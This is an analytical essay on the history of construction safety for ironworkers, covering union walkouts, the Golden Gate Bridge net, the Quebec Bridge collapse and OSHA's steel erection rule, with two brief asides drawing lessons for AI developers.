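By June 2008, eleven or twelve workers had died in 18 months on the casino towers of the Las Vegas Strip, including the six at CityCenter. Alexandra Berzon of the *Las Vegas Sun* described one man's fall. Regulations required a temporary floor or a net no more than two storeys below him, but there was neither. Another of the dead was a safety engineer whose job was to find such problems. According to the *Sun*, state regulators had found that contractors' violations, including poor training, faulty equipment and uncovered holes, contributed to many of the deaths.

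The local building unions gave the general contractor, Perini, until midnight on 2 June to agree to a list of demands. Their consultant said Perini had already accepted the demands informally but hadn't followed through. The next day about 7,000 workers walked off CityCenter and the neighbouring Cosmopolitan site (CPWR, *Lessons Learned from Las Vegas*, 2009). By evening Perini had agreed to everything the unions asked for "and then some" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Strip construction sites back to work*). The terms included safety training and site access for union leaders (Garcia, *Workers end strike over safety at Vegas casino project*, 2008). CPWR then inspected the sites and surveyed the workers, and Perini carried out most of its 17 recommendations.

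The unions won quickly partly because delay was expensive. CityCenter was a $9.2 billion project. If its owners had already spent half of that, financed at 6 per cent a year, each lost day cost them about $750,000 in interest alone. Pressure to finish quickly also makes a contractor vulnerable to a walkout if he can't easily replace the crew. Newspaper coverage of the deaths probably helped too.

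In the six months after the walkout, nobody died on the large Strip sites, Insurance Journal (2008) reported. At the earlier pace, about four deaths would have been expected, with about a 2 per cent chance of none. But the unions walked out after an unusually bad run, so the earlier pace probably overstates the normal danger. If the true rate was half as high, six months without a death would happen by luck about one time in seven. Federal, state and local officials had also stepped in, and the financial crisis stopped work on some Strip projects that year. The walkout probably made the sites safer, but six months is too short to show by how much.

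### Are union sites safer?

The best comparisons of union and non-union building sites come from Ontario. Researchers at the independent Institute for Work & Health examined compensation claims from more than 45,000 construction firms between 2006 and 2012. Unionised firms had fewer lost-time claims, which are for injuries that kept a worker off the job, but more claims for injuries that didn't. The Safety Mag reports 23 per cent fewer lost-time claims, while *Unions linked to injury claims* (Foster, 2015) gives 14 per cent. Perhaps only one of these figures allows for other differences between the firms.

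Robson, Landsman and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2012 to 2018 in *Updating a study on the union effect on safety* (2021). This time unionised firms had a 25 per cent lower rate of lost-time injuries, according to the Institute for Work & Health. The Ontario Construction Secretariat, which represents unions and unionised contractors, sponsored the update and publicised a figure of 31 per cent. Ontario Construction News reported that claims for severe injuries were 29 per cent lower.

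Sheilah Hogg-Johnson, who helped lead the first study, suggested that union firms may train workers better, run better safety programmes and give workers more say. But the study could not show what caused the difference. Union firms may also be larger, do different kinds of work or hire more experienced people, and any of these could make them safer even if the union did nothing.

The difference in claim types is also hard to interpret. Union workers may report more minor injuries because they feel safer doing so, which would explain the extra claims without lost time. But firms can also bring injured workers back early on light duties, as critics of experience rating complain. If union firms did this more often, they would have fewer lost-time claims and more claims without lost time, as the first study found, even if they had just as many accidents. The result for severe injuries is better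 evidence, because severely injured workers are harder to put on light duties.

None of these results concerns deaths, which are too rare for most such studies. Researchers would need data on about 390 deaths to have a good chance of detecting a 25 per cent difference in death rates between two equal groups of ironworkers. At the 2024 figure of 14 deaths a year, gathering that data would take 28 years.

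Even a perfect comparison of union and non-union sites could miss much of what the union did. If unions helped win a federal rule that protects everyone, or trained men who later worked for non-union firms, both kinds of site would become safer and the gap between them might not change.

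## How did engineers and building owners make the work itself safer?

Engineers protected ironworkers from falls with nets, lines and helmets, and changed how they erected frames so that fewer men had to work in dangerous places. Both kinds of change helped union and non-union crews. Builders seem to have adopted most of the new methods because they were faster or cheaper, and nobody has measured how many lives each one saved. The Golden Gate Bridge is the most famous attempt to make high steelwork safe. Its construction had very few fatal accidents, but one killed ten men.

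### Strauss's rules on the Golden Gate Bridge

Joseph Strauss, chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge, set out to keep deaths below the accepted rate of one per million dollars spent. In his final report to the directors, *The Golden Gate Bridge*, Strauss (1938) called that rate "axiomatic". He gave the men better equipment and sacked those who wouldn't use it.

Edward Bullard, a local maker of safety equipment, adapted a miner's helmet into a hard hat for work on the Golden Gate Bridge. The Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *Construction* quotes a historian, Stephen Cassady, who wrote that earlier big jobs had used hard hats and safety lines, but that the Golden Gate was the first to enforce their use with the threat of dismissal. One of the district's exhibits, however, presents the helmets as a first in bridge building. Fred Brusati, an electrician on the bridge,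 recalled in an interview reprinted by ISHN that a man caught on the catwalks without his hat or belt would lose his job. Drinking or showing off at any height also meant dismissal. PBS describes the resident engineer, Russell Cone, as a tough enforcer.

The threat probably worked better because of the Depression. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed, so contractors could easily replace a man they sacked. In the boom of the 1920s, a contractor would have found it harder to sack a good connector for not wearing a hard hat.

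Riveters also wore respirators, because red-hot rivets released lead fumes when they struck the painted steel. Workers had tinted goggles, a field hospital near the wharf, special diets against dizziness, and sauerkraut juice for hangovers.

### The net and the scaffold

Crews began to hang the bridge's deck in the summer of 1936, and Strauss wanted a net beneath them. It was new and expensive, and he met resistance. He told the directors that saving one life would justify the cost, and they agreed to pay about $130,000. The manila rope net had a six-inch mesh and reached ten feet beyond the deck on each side. A travelling crane held its front edge out ahead of the men and released more net as they advanced. The net caught 19 men, who called themselves the Halfway to Hell Club.

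The first death came on 21 October 1936, when a derrick toppled and killed Kermit Moore. A net could not have prevented it.

On 17 February 1937 a crew was removing wooden forms from the underside of the new concrete roadway. The men stood on a five-ton platform that hung from the bridge and rolled along on wheels. As they moved it, one side came loose, and the platform fell into the net and tore away 2,100 feet of it. Twelve men fell 220 feet into the water, and ten died.

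Accounts of the cause differ slightly. The Evening Star's *Golden Gate Bridge* (1937), published the next day, attributed it to a snapped wheel, PBS describes wheels coming off their rail, and KQED reports that workers hadn't attached the platform properly. In each account, a temporary structure put up by the paving contractor failed. Afterwards, Strauss let no new scaffold be used until he had checked and approved it himself.

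He also kept men off the part of the bridge where the net was missing, allowing only materials across, until crews replaced the net on 2 April, more than six weeks after the accident. Ironworkers had always built bridges without nets, and the same men had built this bridge's towers that way. Within a few months of getting a net, the engineers chose to delay the paving rather than let anyone work without it.

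### What the net cost for each life

The net cost $130,000 and caught 19 men, or about $6,800 per man. Under California's compensation law, the family of a man killed at work received three times his yearly earnings, up to $5,000 around 1930, plus $150 for the burial. The maximum later rose, and in the 1940s the Supreme Court of California reviewed an award of $6,000. A man who earned $8 a day for 250 days made $2,000 a year, so his family would have received the maximum. Nineteen such deaths would have cost the contractors' insurers about $98,000, or $117,000 at the later maximum, so the net cost somewhat more than it saved in death benefits alone.

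Some of the 19 might have survived without the net. Two of the twelve men who fell in February survived, and at that rate the net saved about 16 lives at $8,200 each. Some of the 19 might also have stepped more carefully with no net below, and so not fallen.

But the net was still a bargain compared with what the families stood to lose. If each death cost a family ten to twenty years of a man's pay, or $20,000 to $40,000, the net was worth its $130,000 price if it saved seven lives. Strauss's own argument put a much higher value on a life, since spending $130,000 to save one man meant valuing his life at 65 years of a bridgeman's pay.

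The net may also have saved the bridge district money, because Strauss and his men agreed that it made the work go faster. The district owed about $1.52 million a year in interest on its bonds, or $4,200 a day, and couldn't collect tolls until the bridge opened. The net paid for itself if it brought the opening forward by a month.

A steel contractor had much less reason to offer a net. It would have added 4 per cent to the $3.25 million cost of the deck's steelwork, and that might have lost the contractor the job. As the owner, the district could require the net and pay for it without putting any bidder at a disadvantage.

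### A comparison with the Bay Bridge

The San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge went up a few miles away at the same time and opened in November 1936. Four days later Western Worker, the Communist Party's west coast newspaper, printed a list of the dead, *To the Memory of the 23 Who Died Building the Bridge* (1936). It gives a date for each man and a trade for all but one, and blames the deaths on a lack of "safety nets and other proper protection". Financial History magazine (2021) counts 24 deaths.

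Sources disagree even more about the Bay Bridge's cost. Historical Marker Project's *The Bay Bridge* puts it at $78 million, while Financial History gives $53 million. The Golden Gate Bridge also has two cost figures, $27.1 million for construction and $35 million including engineering, financing and a surplus.

| | Golden Gate Bridge | Bay Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 11 | 23 or 24 |
| Fatal accidents | 2 | at least 23 |
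| Cost | $27.1 million or $35 million | $53 million or $78 million |
| Deaths per $1 million | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| Protection from falls | enforced safety lines, net under the deck | some safety lines, no net according to Western Worker |

About the same number of men died per dollar spent on the two bridges, which is surprising given the Golden Gate's reputation. Both had far fewer deaths than the million-dollar rule implied. The bridges differed in the number of fatal accidents. The 23 men on Western Worker's list died on 23 different days, while the Golden Gate had only two fatal accidents in more than four years. If fatal accidents had been equally likely per dollar on both bridges, the chance of the Golden Gate having such a small share of them would have been at most about one in forty.

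The net can't explain all of this. Between January 1933 and May 1936, men built the Golden Gate's piers, anchorages, towers and cables, worth about $19 million, without a net, and none of them died. At the Bay Bridge's rate, about six to nine would have died. So the helmets, lines and strict discipline may have mattered more than the net.

Still, two bridges are weak evidence. The Bay Bridge was a different kind of job, more than eight miles long, with a tunnel through an island and foundations in very deep water. Only 12 of the 23 men on the list were bridgemen or riggers. The others included four carpenters, a caulker and a diver, and a net under the deck could not have saved the diver. Dollars spent are also a poor substitute for hours worked, but nobody seems to have published the hours for either bridge. The Golden Gate's total also depends heavily on one morning when the net failed.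 If it had held, the total would have been one death, and Strauss's rules would look much more effective.

### Changes in building methods

Outside these two bridges, much of the improvement probably came from new ways of building. A new method can save lives by making each hour of work safer or by requiring fewer workers, but the death rate per worker measures only the first effect. If two men with bolts could do the work of a four-man riveting gang in the same time, and each man faced the same danger per hour, deaths per building would fall by half while the death rate per worker stayed the same. The 26-fold fall in the ironworkers' death rate since 1911-12 therefore leaves out any lives that builders saved by needing fewer men.

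Men who dug foundations underwater often worked in compressed air, which kept the water out. Under pressure, nitrogen dissolves in the blood, and if the pressure drops too fast it forms bubbles that cause decompression sickness. In 1890 the engineer Ernest Moir took over a tunnel under the Hudson River where about one man in four was dying each year. He installed a chamber where sick men could go back under pressure and come out of it slowly. By his account, two of about 120 men died in the next 15 months, a rate of 1.3 per cent a year. In 1908 the physiologist John Scott Haldane and his colleagues published a method for preventing the illness. They found that a man could quickly drop to half the absolute pressure he had been working at, for example from three atmospheres to one and a half, but then had to decompress more slowly.

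These changes were for safety, and employers lost time to them. The Bay Bridge's builders avoided much of the danger by dredging out their deepest foundations from the surface, with nobody at the bottom. But they had little choice, because at 240 feet the pressure is about eight times normal, far more than men could work in. Divers could still get the bends. At least one died of them on the Bay Bridge, and on the Golden Gate the tides sometimes forced divers up before they were ready. None of this helped ironworkers much, because they rarely worked in foundations.

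**Bolts and welds.** Riveting crews threw red-hot rivets to men on narrow beams, with a forge burning nearby. American engineers adopted a standard for high-strength bolts in 1951, and bolts then replaced rivets on most new frames. Bolting eliminated riveting's burns and fires and most of its lead fumes, but contractors liked it mainly because it took fewer and less specialised men. According to Google Arts & Culture, the western towers of the Bay Bridge had more than 500,000 rivets, which engineers later replaced with bolts because rivets could shear under certain conditions. Welding saved steel as well as labour, and fabricators could do much of it in a shop on the ground, but on site it exposed men to fumes, burns and electric shocks.

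Crews using derricks had to take them apart or hoist them up every few floors, and the derricks depended on stays that could fail. Tower cranes, which spread in American cities from the 1960s, could climb with the building and place steel over a wide area. Builders bought them for speed, but they also reduced the work of moving and anchoring derricks. Raising a tower crane is dangerous too, as the seven deaths on East 51st Street in 2008 showed.

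**Early floors.** Men used to lay loose planks over the beams and move them up as the frame rose, or skip them when in a hurry. After the Second World War, builders increasingly used sheets of corrugated steel, which became part of the finished floor. A contractor had to buy the sheets anyway, so laying them early cost him little. The sheets shorten a fall from a beam and protect anyone below from dropped tools, but they don't prevent the fall, and the men who lay them still work at an open edge.

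Perimeter cables are wire ropes strung between the outer columns as a guardrail. They barely speed up the work, so builders must have adopted them for safety. They cost little if the designer plans for them, because a fabricator can punch the holes in the columns before the steel leaves the shop. Without those holes, an ironworker may have to improvise a fixing at the edge of a high floor, which is slower and more dangerous.

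**Assembly on the ground.** When a crew bolts several beams together on the ground and a crane lifts them as one piece, the men spend fewer hours at height. If this moves 40 per cent of the crew's hours to the ground, and work there is a tenth as dangerous, their overall risk falls by 36 per cent. Builders usually do this because men work faster and more accurately on the ground. But it can replace many small risks with one large one. The builders of L'Ambiance Plaza cast its concrete floors at ground level and jacked them up the columns, and 28 men died when the building collapsed.

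So only decompression practice and perimeter cables were mainly for safety. The rest were largely by-products of the search for cheaper and faster ways to build. The Empire State Building is an example of how speed and safety could go together. Its designers used standard parts and avoided hand-fitting on site, and its builders installed small railways on each floor to move materials. The frame was complete in about six months. Officially, five workers died in about seven million hours of work, a rate of 143 per 100,000 full-time equivalents. A newspaper reported 14 deaths, which would make the rate 400. Both rates are well below the ironworkers' 1,000 per 100,000 in 1911-12, although the Empire State figures cover all the trades on the site.

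The new methods probably don't explain the steepest part of the fall, however. Bolts, steel floor sheets and tower cranes were all common by about 1980, but the ironworkers' death rate seems to have fallen slowly between 1950 and 1992 and quickly only after that. The main effect of the new methods may have been to reduce the number of men a building needed.

### The Quebec Bridge and failures of design

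Nets and harnesses don't protect workers when the whole structure falls. The Quebec Bridge collapse in August 1907 killed 75 of the 86 men working on it, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Bridge Disaster*. Fifty of the dead were union members, nearly half as many as the union lost to all accidents in 1911-12.

The bridge failed at its lower chords, the long steel members along the bottom of each arm, which the weight above squeezed lengthwise. A Royal Commission found the design of these chords defective. It also found that the engineers had made a "grave error" by assuming too low a weight for the bridge and never correcting it, as quoted in Structure's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*. The force on each chord rises with the bridge's weight, so the mistake made every chord look safer than it was. The commission thought this error would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had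 been strong enough. It added that nobody yet understood steel columns well enough to design such a bridge economically.

A second engineer might have caught the mistake. ENR reports that Canada's minister of railways and canals wanted to hire someone to check the work of Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, and have the final say over the design. Cooper and the companies objected strongly, and the minister gave in. Cooper was in poor health and never visited the site once work on the superstructure began. On the day the bridge fell, he sent a warning by telegram from New York to the steel company's office in Pennsylvania. It arrived at 1.15 p.m., according to Structure's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, but the men were still on the bridge when it collapsed more than four hours later.

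The government rebuilt the bridge with much heavier arms. In 1916 the new centre span fell into the river as crews were hoisting it into place, and 13 more men died.

Everyday falls and design failures call for different remedies. Falls from beams happen often enough that a builder can count them, try planks or a net, and count again. A collapse may happen only once, on a bridge bigger than any before it, so a good record up to that day is a poor measure of the danger. A second set of calculations helps, done by someone with the power to stop the work. Strauss came to much the same remedy after his scaffold fell. An AI developer that judged its safety by its minor incidents could make the same mistake as the engineers at Quebec.

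### Redesigning the job or blaming the worker

Safety engineers came to reject the view, held by the Pittsburgh employers in Eastman's study, that careless workers caused nearly all accidents. Even when carelessness did cause an accident, that explanation gave the engineers nothing to fix.

Eastman investigated the death of Angelo Guira, a teenage steelworker. Guira sat at the end of a trough and pulled a lever to tip out each red-hot pipe as it arrived. One day a second pipe came before he had cleared the first, and the second pipe went through his body. The day foreman had told him that sitting there was dangerous, but the night foreman allowed it. After he died, the company put up a guard plate. Guira may have been a little slow, but the plate would have saved him anyway.

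A rough calculation shows how little workers could have improved safety just by taking more care. Suppose an ironworker crosses an open beam 100 times a day for 250 days a year, and his yearly risk of death is one per cent, all of it from falls on these crossings. His risk of a fatal slip is then one in 2.5 million per crossing. A lecture or a poster seems very unlikely to make him twice as reliable. Planks on the floor below would make many of his slips survivable, and assembling more of the steel on the ground would mean fewer crossings.

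Aldrich estimates that safety equipment and practices reduced injury rates in American manufacturing by 3.7 per cent a year between 1926 and 1945, or about half in total. The estimate allows for shorter hours and fewer new workers, so it is good evidence that managers could make work much safer for the same kind of people. But it covers training and rules as well as machinery, and factories are easier to redesign than building sites.

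The case against blaming workers can also go too far. One steel company found that men in their first 30 days had accidents at twelve times the average rate, so what a worker knows matters a great deal. The Golden Gate's longest stretch without a death came before the net was installed, when Strauss relied heavily on hats, lines and the threat of firing. Protection can also make people bolder, as the men who jumped into the net showed. A better argument is that the employer decides most of what makes a worker careful or careless, including his training, equipment and deadline. On that view, a foreman who fires a man for not wearing his belt is part of redesigning the work, provided that the belt works and there is somewhere to tie it.

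### Owners who chose safer contractors

The Golden Gate's directors paid for safety directly, but from the 1980s some large private owners tried to improve it by hiring contractors with better safety records. In 1982 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, estimated that accidents on industrial, utility and commercial building projects cost $8.9 billion a year, or 6.5 per cent of what owners spent on those projects. Owners ultimately paid this through higher bids. The Roundtable urged them to check contractors' injury rates and insurance modifiers before awarding work.

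Chemical and oil companies had a further reason to care, because a contractor's mistake could destroy the plant. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people while a contractor's crew was doing maintenance. Some of these companies already knew a lot about safety. DuPont had cut its own injury rate by 96 per cent between 1912 and 1937.

An owner of this kind can hold every bidder to the same safety terms, which no single contractor can do. The owner can also tell the designer to include the holes for perimeter cables in the drawings. Owners who build often have the most influence, because a contractor who wants the next job has to work safely on this one. A developer putting up a single tower has less influence.

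The evidence that this saved lives is suggestive at best. In 2006, Xinyu Huang and Jimmie Hinze found lower injury rates on large projects where the owner took a more active part in safety. But owners who care about safety probably hire firms that would have been safe anyway, and a contractor who needs a low injury rate to win work has a reason to hide injuries.

Ironwork and power-line work became much less deadly in the 1990s but construction as a whole did not, which fits the idea that owners helped. Power companies are large owners that buy the same work year after year, and ironworkers spend much of their time on big projects. Many other building workers put up houses or small shops for owners who never ask about a safety record. Nobody has tested this explanation, though, and other things changed in both trades at about the same time.

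A wealthy owner and a large contractor were no guarantee of safety, however, as the deaths at CityCenter showed.

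## What did government safety rules add?

A government can require every builder to take the same precautions, including the small contractors whom insurers and large owners barely influenced. American states imposed such requirements unevenly until Congress created a national system in 1970. Federal rules probably made some ironwork safer, but most of the steep fall in the ironworkers' death rate in the 1990s came before the main federal rule on steel erection took effect.

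### State codes before 1970

Each state decided for itself whether to regulate building work. Maine had a safety law for factories but none for construction. In its *Report to 97th Legislature* (1955), the state's Special Committee to Study Safeguards in Construction Projects counted 30 construction deaths between January 1950 and September 1954. Construction employed about 4 per cent of Maine's non-farm workers but accounted for a fifth of the state's reported work deaths.

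The committee gave no death rate, but its figures imply about 12,000 construction workers and 53 deaths per 100,000 of them a year. Because that rate rests on only 30 deaths, the underlying rate could have been between 36 and 76. National estimates for construction in 1950 run from 51 to 92 per 100,000 full-time-equivalent workers. So Maine doesn't look more dangerous than the country as a whole, where most states had a construction safety law. The state laws may have done little. But Maine also put up few tall buildings, and the count may have missed some deaths because employers could stay out of workers' compensation.

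The committee asked the other 47 states what they did, and 42 replied. Of these, 35 had safety laws for construction, but only 26 provided for regular inspections. The same number required builders to tell the state when a project began; without that notice, an inspector might not know the site existed. Most officials were sure that their codes had greatly reduced accidents, but they were judging their own work, and no state could supply usable figures from before and after it adopted its law.

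Maine's committee wanted a board of contractors, workers, an insurer and officials to write a safety code. An inspector who found a dangerous scaffold could tag it, and nobody could use it until the contractor made it safe. Even so, the state's researchers thought the problem called for education more than policing.

By their figures, workers' compensation also covered little of a family's loss. The 30 workers who died would have earned more than $3 million had they lived a normal span, but their families could have received at most $250,500 in death and burial benefits, about a twelfth as much.

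### The acts of 1969 and 1970

According to OSHA's *Safety Standards for Steel Erection* (2001), the Construction Safety Act of 1969 provided for safety standards on building work that the federal government financed or assisted. It did not cover a privately financed office tower. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covered nearly all private employers, and in May 1971 the Secretary of Labor extended the new construction standards to them.

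The 1970 act gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously hurt someone. They must also follow OSHA's detailed standards. Inspectors can arrive without warning and cite an employer for violations. The maximum fine was initially $1,000 for a serious violation and $10,000 for a wilful or repeated one. A wilful violation that kills a worker is also a crime, punishable by up to six months in jail for a first offence. States can run their own programmes if these are at least as effective as the federal one.

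The law also limits how much safety OSHA can demand. A standard must substantially reduce a significant risk, at a cost the industry can absorb or pass on without threatening its long-term profitability or competitive structure. This comes close to defining a tolerated death rate in law, since OSHA can't require an industry to prevent deaths if doing so would ruin it.

The first standards required little of steel erectors. After years of litigation, the courts settled that employers had to protect ironworkers from falls starting at 30 feet inside a multi-storey frame, and at 25 feet outside it or on a single-storey building. In January 1998, a worker walking along a steel rafter died after falling 23 feet 6 inches, which was below both thresholds.

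OSHA left these standards almost unchanged for thirty years. The ironworkers' death rate was perhaps 100 to 200 per 100,000 around 1971 and about 145 in 1992, so there is no clear sign that ironwork became safer in OSHA's first two decades. But the earlier estimate is too rough to rule out an improvement.

### Why the 1994 fall standard left out ironworkers

In 1994 OSHA began to require fall protection for most building workers at 6 feet, but it excluded steel erection, partly because a 1986 draft had caused confusion. The draft implied that separate rules would still apply to connectors, and many contractors couldn't tell which rules would govern their work. In 1988 OSHA said it would write a separate standard for falls in steel erection.

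Harnesses were also less practical for connectors. A carpenter on a finished floor can often clip to something overhead, but a connector works on a narrow beam at the top of the frame, where there may be nothing above his feet to clip to. A harness also takes some distance to stop a fall, because the worker drops until the line tightens and keeps falling while the equipment slows him. OSHA reported that this total distance ranged from 3 to 23 feet with a shock-absorbing line, depending on the equipment and where the worker attached it. One manufacturer advised at least 12.5 feet of clear space below the worker. Storeys were usually 12.5 to 15 feet high, so a man working closer to the floor might hit it before his harness stopped him.

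Some builders had found ways round this. Kellogg Brown & Root told OSHA that it had required fall protection at 6 feet for eight years, and that it put workers on aerial lifts when they had nowhere else to tie off. W.S. Bellows adopted a 6-foot policy in 1994 and credited it with higher productivity, lower insurance costs and saved lives. These companies showed that ironworkers could be protected at 6 feet on at least some jobs, though both were general contractors reporting their own success, and a small steel erector might have found it harder.

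### Negotiating a new rule

OSHA started drafting a new steel erection standard in 1984 but published no proposal for 14 years. In 1994, on a consultant's advice, it asked the people the rule would affect to negotiate one. EHS Today's *Negotiating a Better Standard for Steel Erectors* reports that twenty people from government, industry and labour met 11 times over 18 months. Three came from the ironworkers' union, and others represented steel erectors, general contractors and other unions.

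They argued most about fall protection, especially for connectors. Ironworkers described escaping from collapsing frames and swinging beams because no line held them. Lyons had made the same argument in the 1970s. But the committee could hear only from men who had survived working without a line. One contractor later told OSHA about two workers hit by incoming loads. The one who was tied off broke an arm, while the other fell from the building and died.

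Accident figures didn't settle whether connectors should have to tie off. In an 11-year study of steel erection deaths, slips caused 24 per cent and collapses 16 per cent. A line would probably have saved many of those who slipped. But the study covered all ironworkers, not just connectors, and as a study of deaths it couldn't include men who survived because they were free to jump clear. The committee compromised by letting connectors choose whether to tie off at lower heights. Some members agreed only after OSHA promised to check the accident figures within three years.

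The committee had a draft by December 1995. OSHA published the final rule in January 2001, but a White House review delayed its effective date to 18 January 2002, according to ISHN's *Steel erection standard takes effect January 2002*. OSHA forecast that the rule would save 22 lives a year. If that was right, the rule would have prevented about 130 deaths if it had taken effect six years earlier, when the draft was ready.

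EHS Today's *New Steel Erection Standard Issued* reports that labour and management members of the committee complained that OSHA had departed from what they had agreed. The American Institute of Steel Construction, an industry body, thought OSHA had largely followed the committee (AISC 2001, its guide to the new rule). The institute seems to have been right about falls, at least, because OSHA kept the committee's main height limit and both exceptions to it.

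### What the 2001 rule required

The new rule required most ironworkers at heights of 15 feet or more to have protection, such as a net, a guardrail or a harness tied to the frame.

| Worker | Protection required before the rule | Protection required under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most ironworkers | above 25 or 30 feet, depending on the building and the side of the fall | above 15 feet |
| Connectors | same as other ironworkers | above 30 feet or two storeys, whichever is less; equipment available above 15 feet |
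| Trained workers laying the edge of a metal deck | same as other ironworkers | above 30 feet or two storeys, whichever is less, if the employer sets up a controlled zone |
| Most other building workers | above 6 feet, from the 1994 standard | no change |

When a connector worked between 15 and 30 feet up, his employer had to give him training, a harness and somewhere to attach it. He could leave the harness unattached if he judged that this would avoid a danger.

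Decking, the laying of metal sheets across beams to form a floor or roof, accounted for 23 per cent of the deaths in the 11-year study, more than any other activity. The rule let employers mark off a controlled zone, at most 90 feet wide and 90 feet deep, where trained workers could lay sheets without a harness. Nobody else could go in, and the crew could leave no more than 3,000 square feet of sheets unfastened. Some of the people killed in decking accidents were roofers or other workers who had stepped onto loose sheets, so keeping such workers out could save lives even if the deck crew was no safer.

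OSHA also tried to prevent collapses by requiring at least four bolts at the foot of each column. In October 1997 a worker on a ladder was connecting a beam to a 21-foot column when the column came off its foundation bolts, knocked him from the ladder and killed him. Nearly all builders had been using two bolts, and only about a tenth used four. Two bolts in a line can act as a hinge, so a column can tip over before other steel holds it in place.

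A designer can put four bolts in the drawings and an inspector can count them, but checking whether a connector had a good reason to unclip his harness on a particular beam is much harder. Rules for AI developers would also be easier to enforce if they required something that inspectors could check as easily as counting bolts.

The rule also required crews to put up perimeter cables as soon as the deck was down, and columns had to arrive with holes or fittings for the cables wherever the design allowed.

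### OSHA's forecast

OSHA estimated that about 35 ironworkers died each year between 1994 and 1998. It expected full compliance with the existing standard to prevent 8 of these deaths, and full compliance with the new standard to prevent another 22. That would leave 5 deaths a year among about 57,000 workers, or 9 per 100,000, which is roughly the rate for all construction in 2024.

Nothing like this happened in the first few years. Deaths averaged about 33 a year in 2003-05, although a change in occupational codes makes the comparison inexact. *Steel Erection Fatalities in the Construction Industry* (Beavers, Moore and Schriver, 2009) used 166 OSHA case files on deaths from 2000 to 2005, about 28 a year. By 2024 annual deaths had fallen to 14, but the workforce had also shrunk, to about 37,000.

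The forecast assumed that every employer would obey the rules, so it was closer to an upper limit than a prediction. OSHA promised to evaluate the rule after three years, but a search found no published evaluation.

The rule may still have been worth its cost. OSHA estimated that it would cost $78.4 million a year and save $29.1 million by preventing injuries. If the rule saved 22 lives a year, each life saved cost about $2.2 million after subtracting the injury savings. If it achieved only a quarter of the expected benefits, each cost about $13 million. The most expensive requirement, slip-resistant coatings on the steel, accounted for $29.5 million of the yearly cost, but OSHA withdrew it in 2006 before it took effect. Without the coatings, the $13 million figure falls to less than $8 million, assuming they would have saved nobody.

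The cost of the rule could also matter much more to contractors than to owners. OSHA calculated that specialist steel erectors would lose 6.5 per cent of their profits if they had to absorb their share of the cost. But the whole cost was 0.07 per cent of the value of steel-framed construction, so owners would hardly notice it if every bidder had to pay.

A national rule also applied to firms with little to gain from a good insurance record, including many small ones. In 1998, 69 per cent of the 4,675 steel erection businesses had fewer than ten employees.

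### Why the death rate fell before the rule

The ironworkers' death rate had already fallen to 60 per 100,000 by 2000 and averaged about 69 in 2003-05, so it did not obviously drop when the rule took effect.

One explanation is that builders adopted the precautions early. The union and several large contractors had helped write the draft rule, and knew by the end of 1995 roughly what it would require. OSHA estimated that by 2001, between 50 and 98 per cent of projects already provided the fall-arrest equipment the new rule required. The share was highest on the tallest buildings, so the rule had little left to change on skyscrapers. Three-quarters of workers were already getting suitable safety training.

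But much of the fall may have come too soon for this to explain it. OSHA's figure of 35 deaths a year among 57,000 workers in 1994-98 gives a rate of 62 per 100,000, or 77 per 100,000 full-time equivalents if those workers averaged 1,600 hours a year. Both rates are about half the 1992 rate and close to the rate in 2003-05. If they are right, the death rate had already dropped by the mid-1990s, when the committee was still negotiating or had only just finished. The comparison is rough because the worker counts come from different surveys.

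Other federal changes may have helped. Congress raised OSHA's maximum fines sevenfold in 1990. The 1994 standard gave general contractors a reason to apply one 6-foot rule to everyone on a site, as Bellows did, even though the law didn't require it for ironworkers. But these changes affected every building trade, and most trades hardly improved, so something more specific to ironwork probably mattered too.

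The four-bolt requirement should have made more difference after 2002, because few builders already met it. But even if it had prevented every collapse death, the overall rate would have fallen only from about 69 to 58. With around 30 deaths a year, random variation could easily hide a change of that size.

The rate did fall later, to about 30 in 2009. This could be a delayed effect of the rule, since contractors needed time to train their crews and OSHA exempted some projects already under way. The drop also came during a building slump, when contractors may have kept their most experienced workers.

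### Do inspections prevent injuries?

Comparing inspected firms with others doesn't reliably show whether inspections work, because inspectors often go where they expect trouble or where somebody has just been hurt. Inspected firms may therefore look worse than average, or improve after a bad year even if the inspection had no effect. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that statistical adjustments for such differences can still give very inaccurate results.

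Researchers could avoid this problem in California, where the safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these workplaces with eligible ones that were not chosen. The sample included more than 400 inspected single-plant firms, according to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

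Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a margin of error from 2 to 18 per cent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business. Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represented employers, argued in *The evidence is in* that it would have been a bigger story if enforcement had made no difference.

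This is the best evidence that inspections prevent injuries, but it is weak evidence that they prevent deaths. The press release, *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012), overstated the results. Suppose the 400 firms had fifty workers each and a death rate of 9.2 per 100,000, the 2024 rate for construction. They would have had about two deaths a year in total, and a 9.4 per cent reduction would have prevented one death every six years, too few for a study of this size to detect.

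Inspections might reduce deaths more than injuries if inspectors concentrate on the deadliest hazards, such as open edges. They might also be less effective on a building site than in a plant, because a crew can move to a new floor the day after the inspector leaves. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that a later randomised trial of federal inspections covered only workplaces outside construction, so it can't settle either question for construction.

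### Few inspectors and small fines

American unions have long complained that OSHA has too few inspectors and that its fines are too small to frighten anybody. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, makes this case in its 2026 report, which EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* summarises:

| | 1991 | 2025 fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and state inspectors | 1,953 | 1,651 |
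| Workplaces covered | 6.5 million | 12 million |
| Workers per inspector | 54,952 | 93,877 |
| Years for federal OSHA to inspect every workplace once | 84 | 191 |

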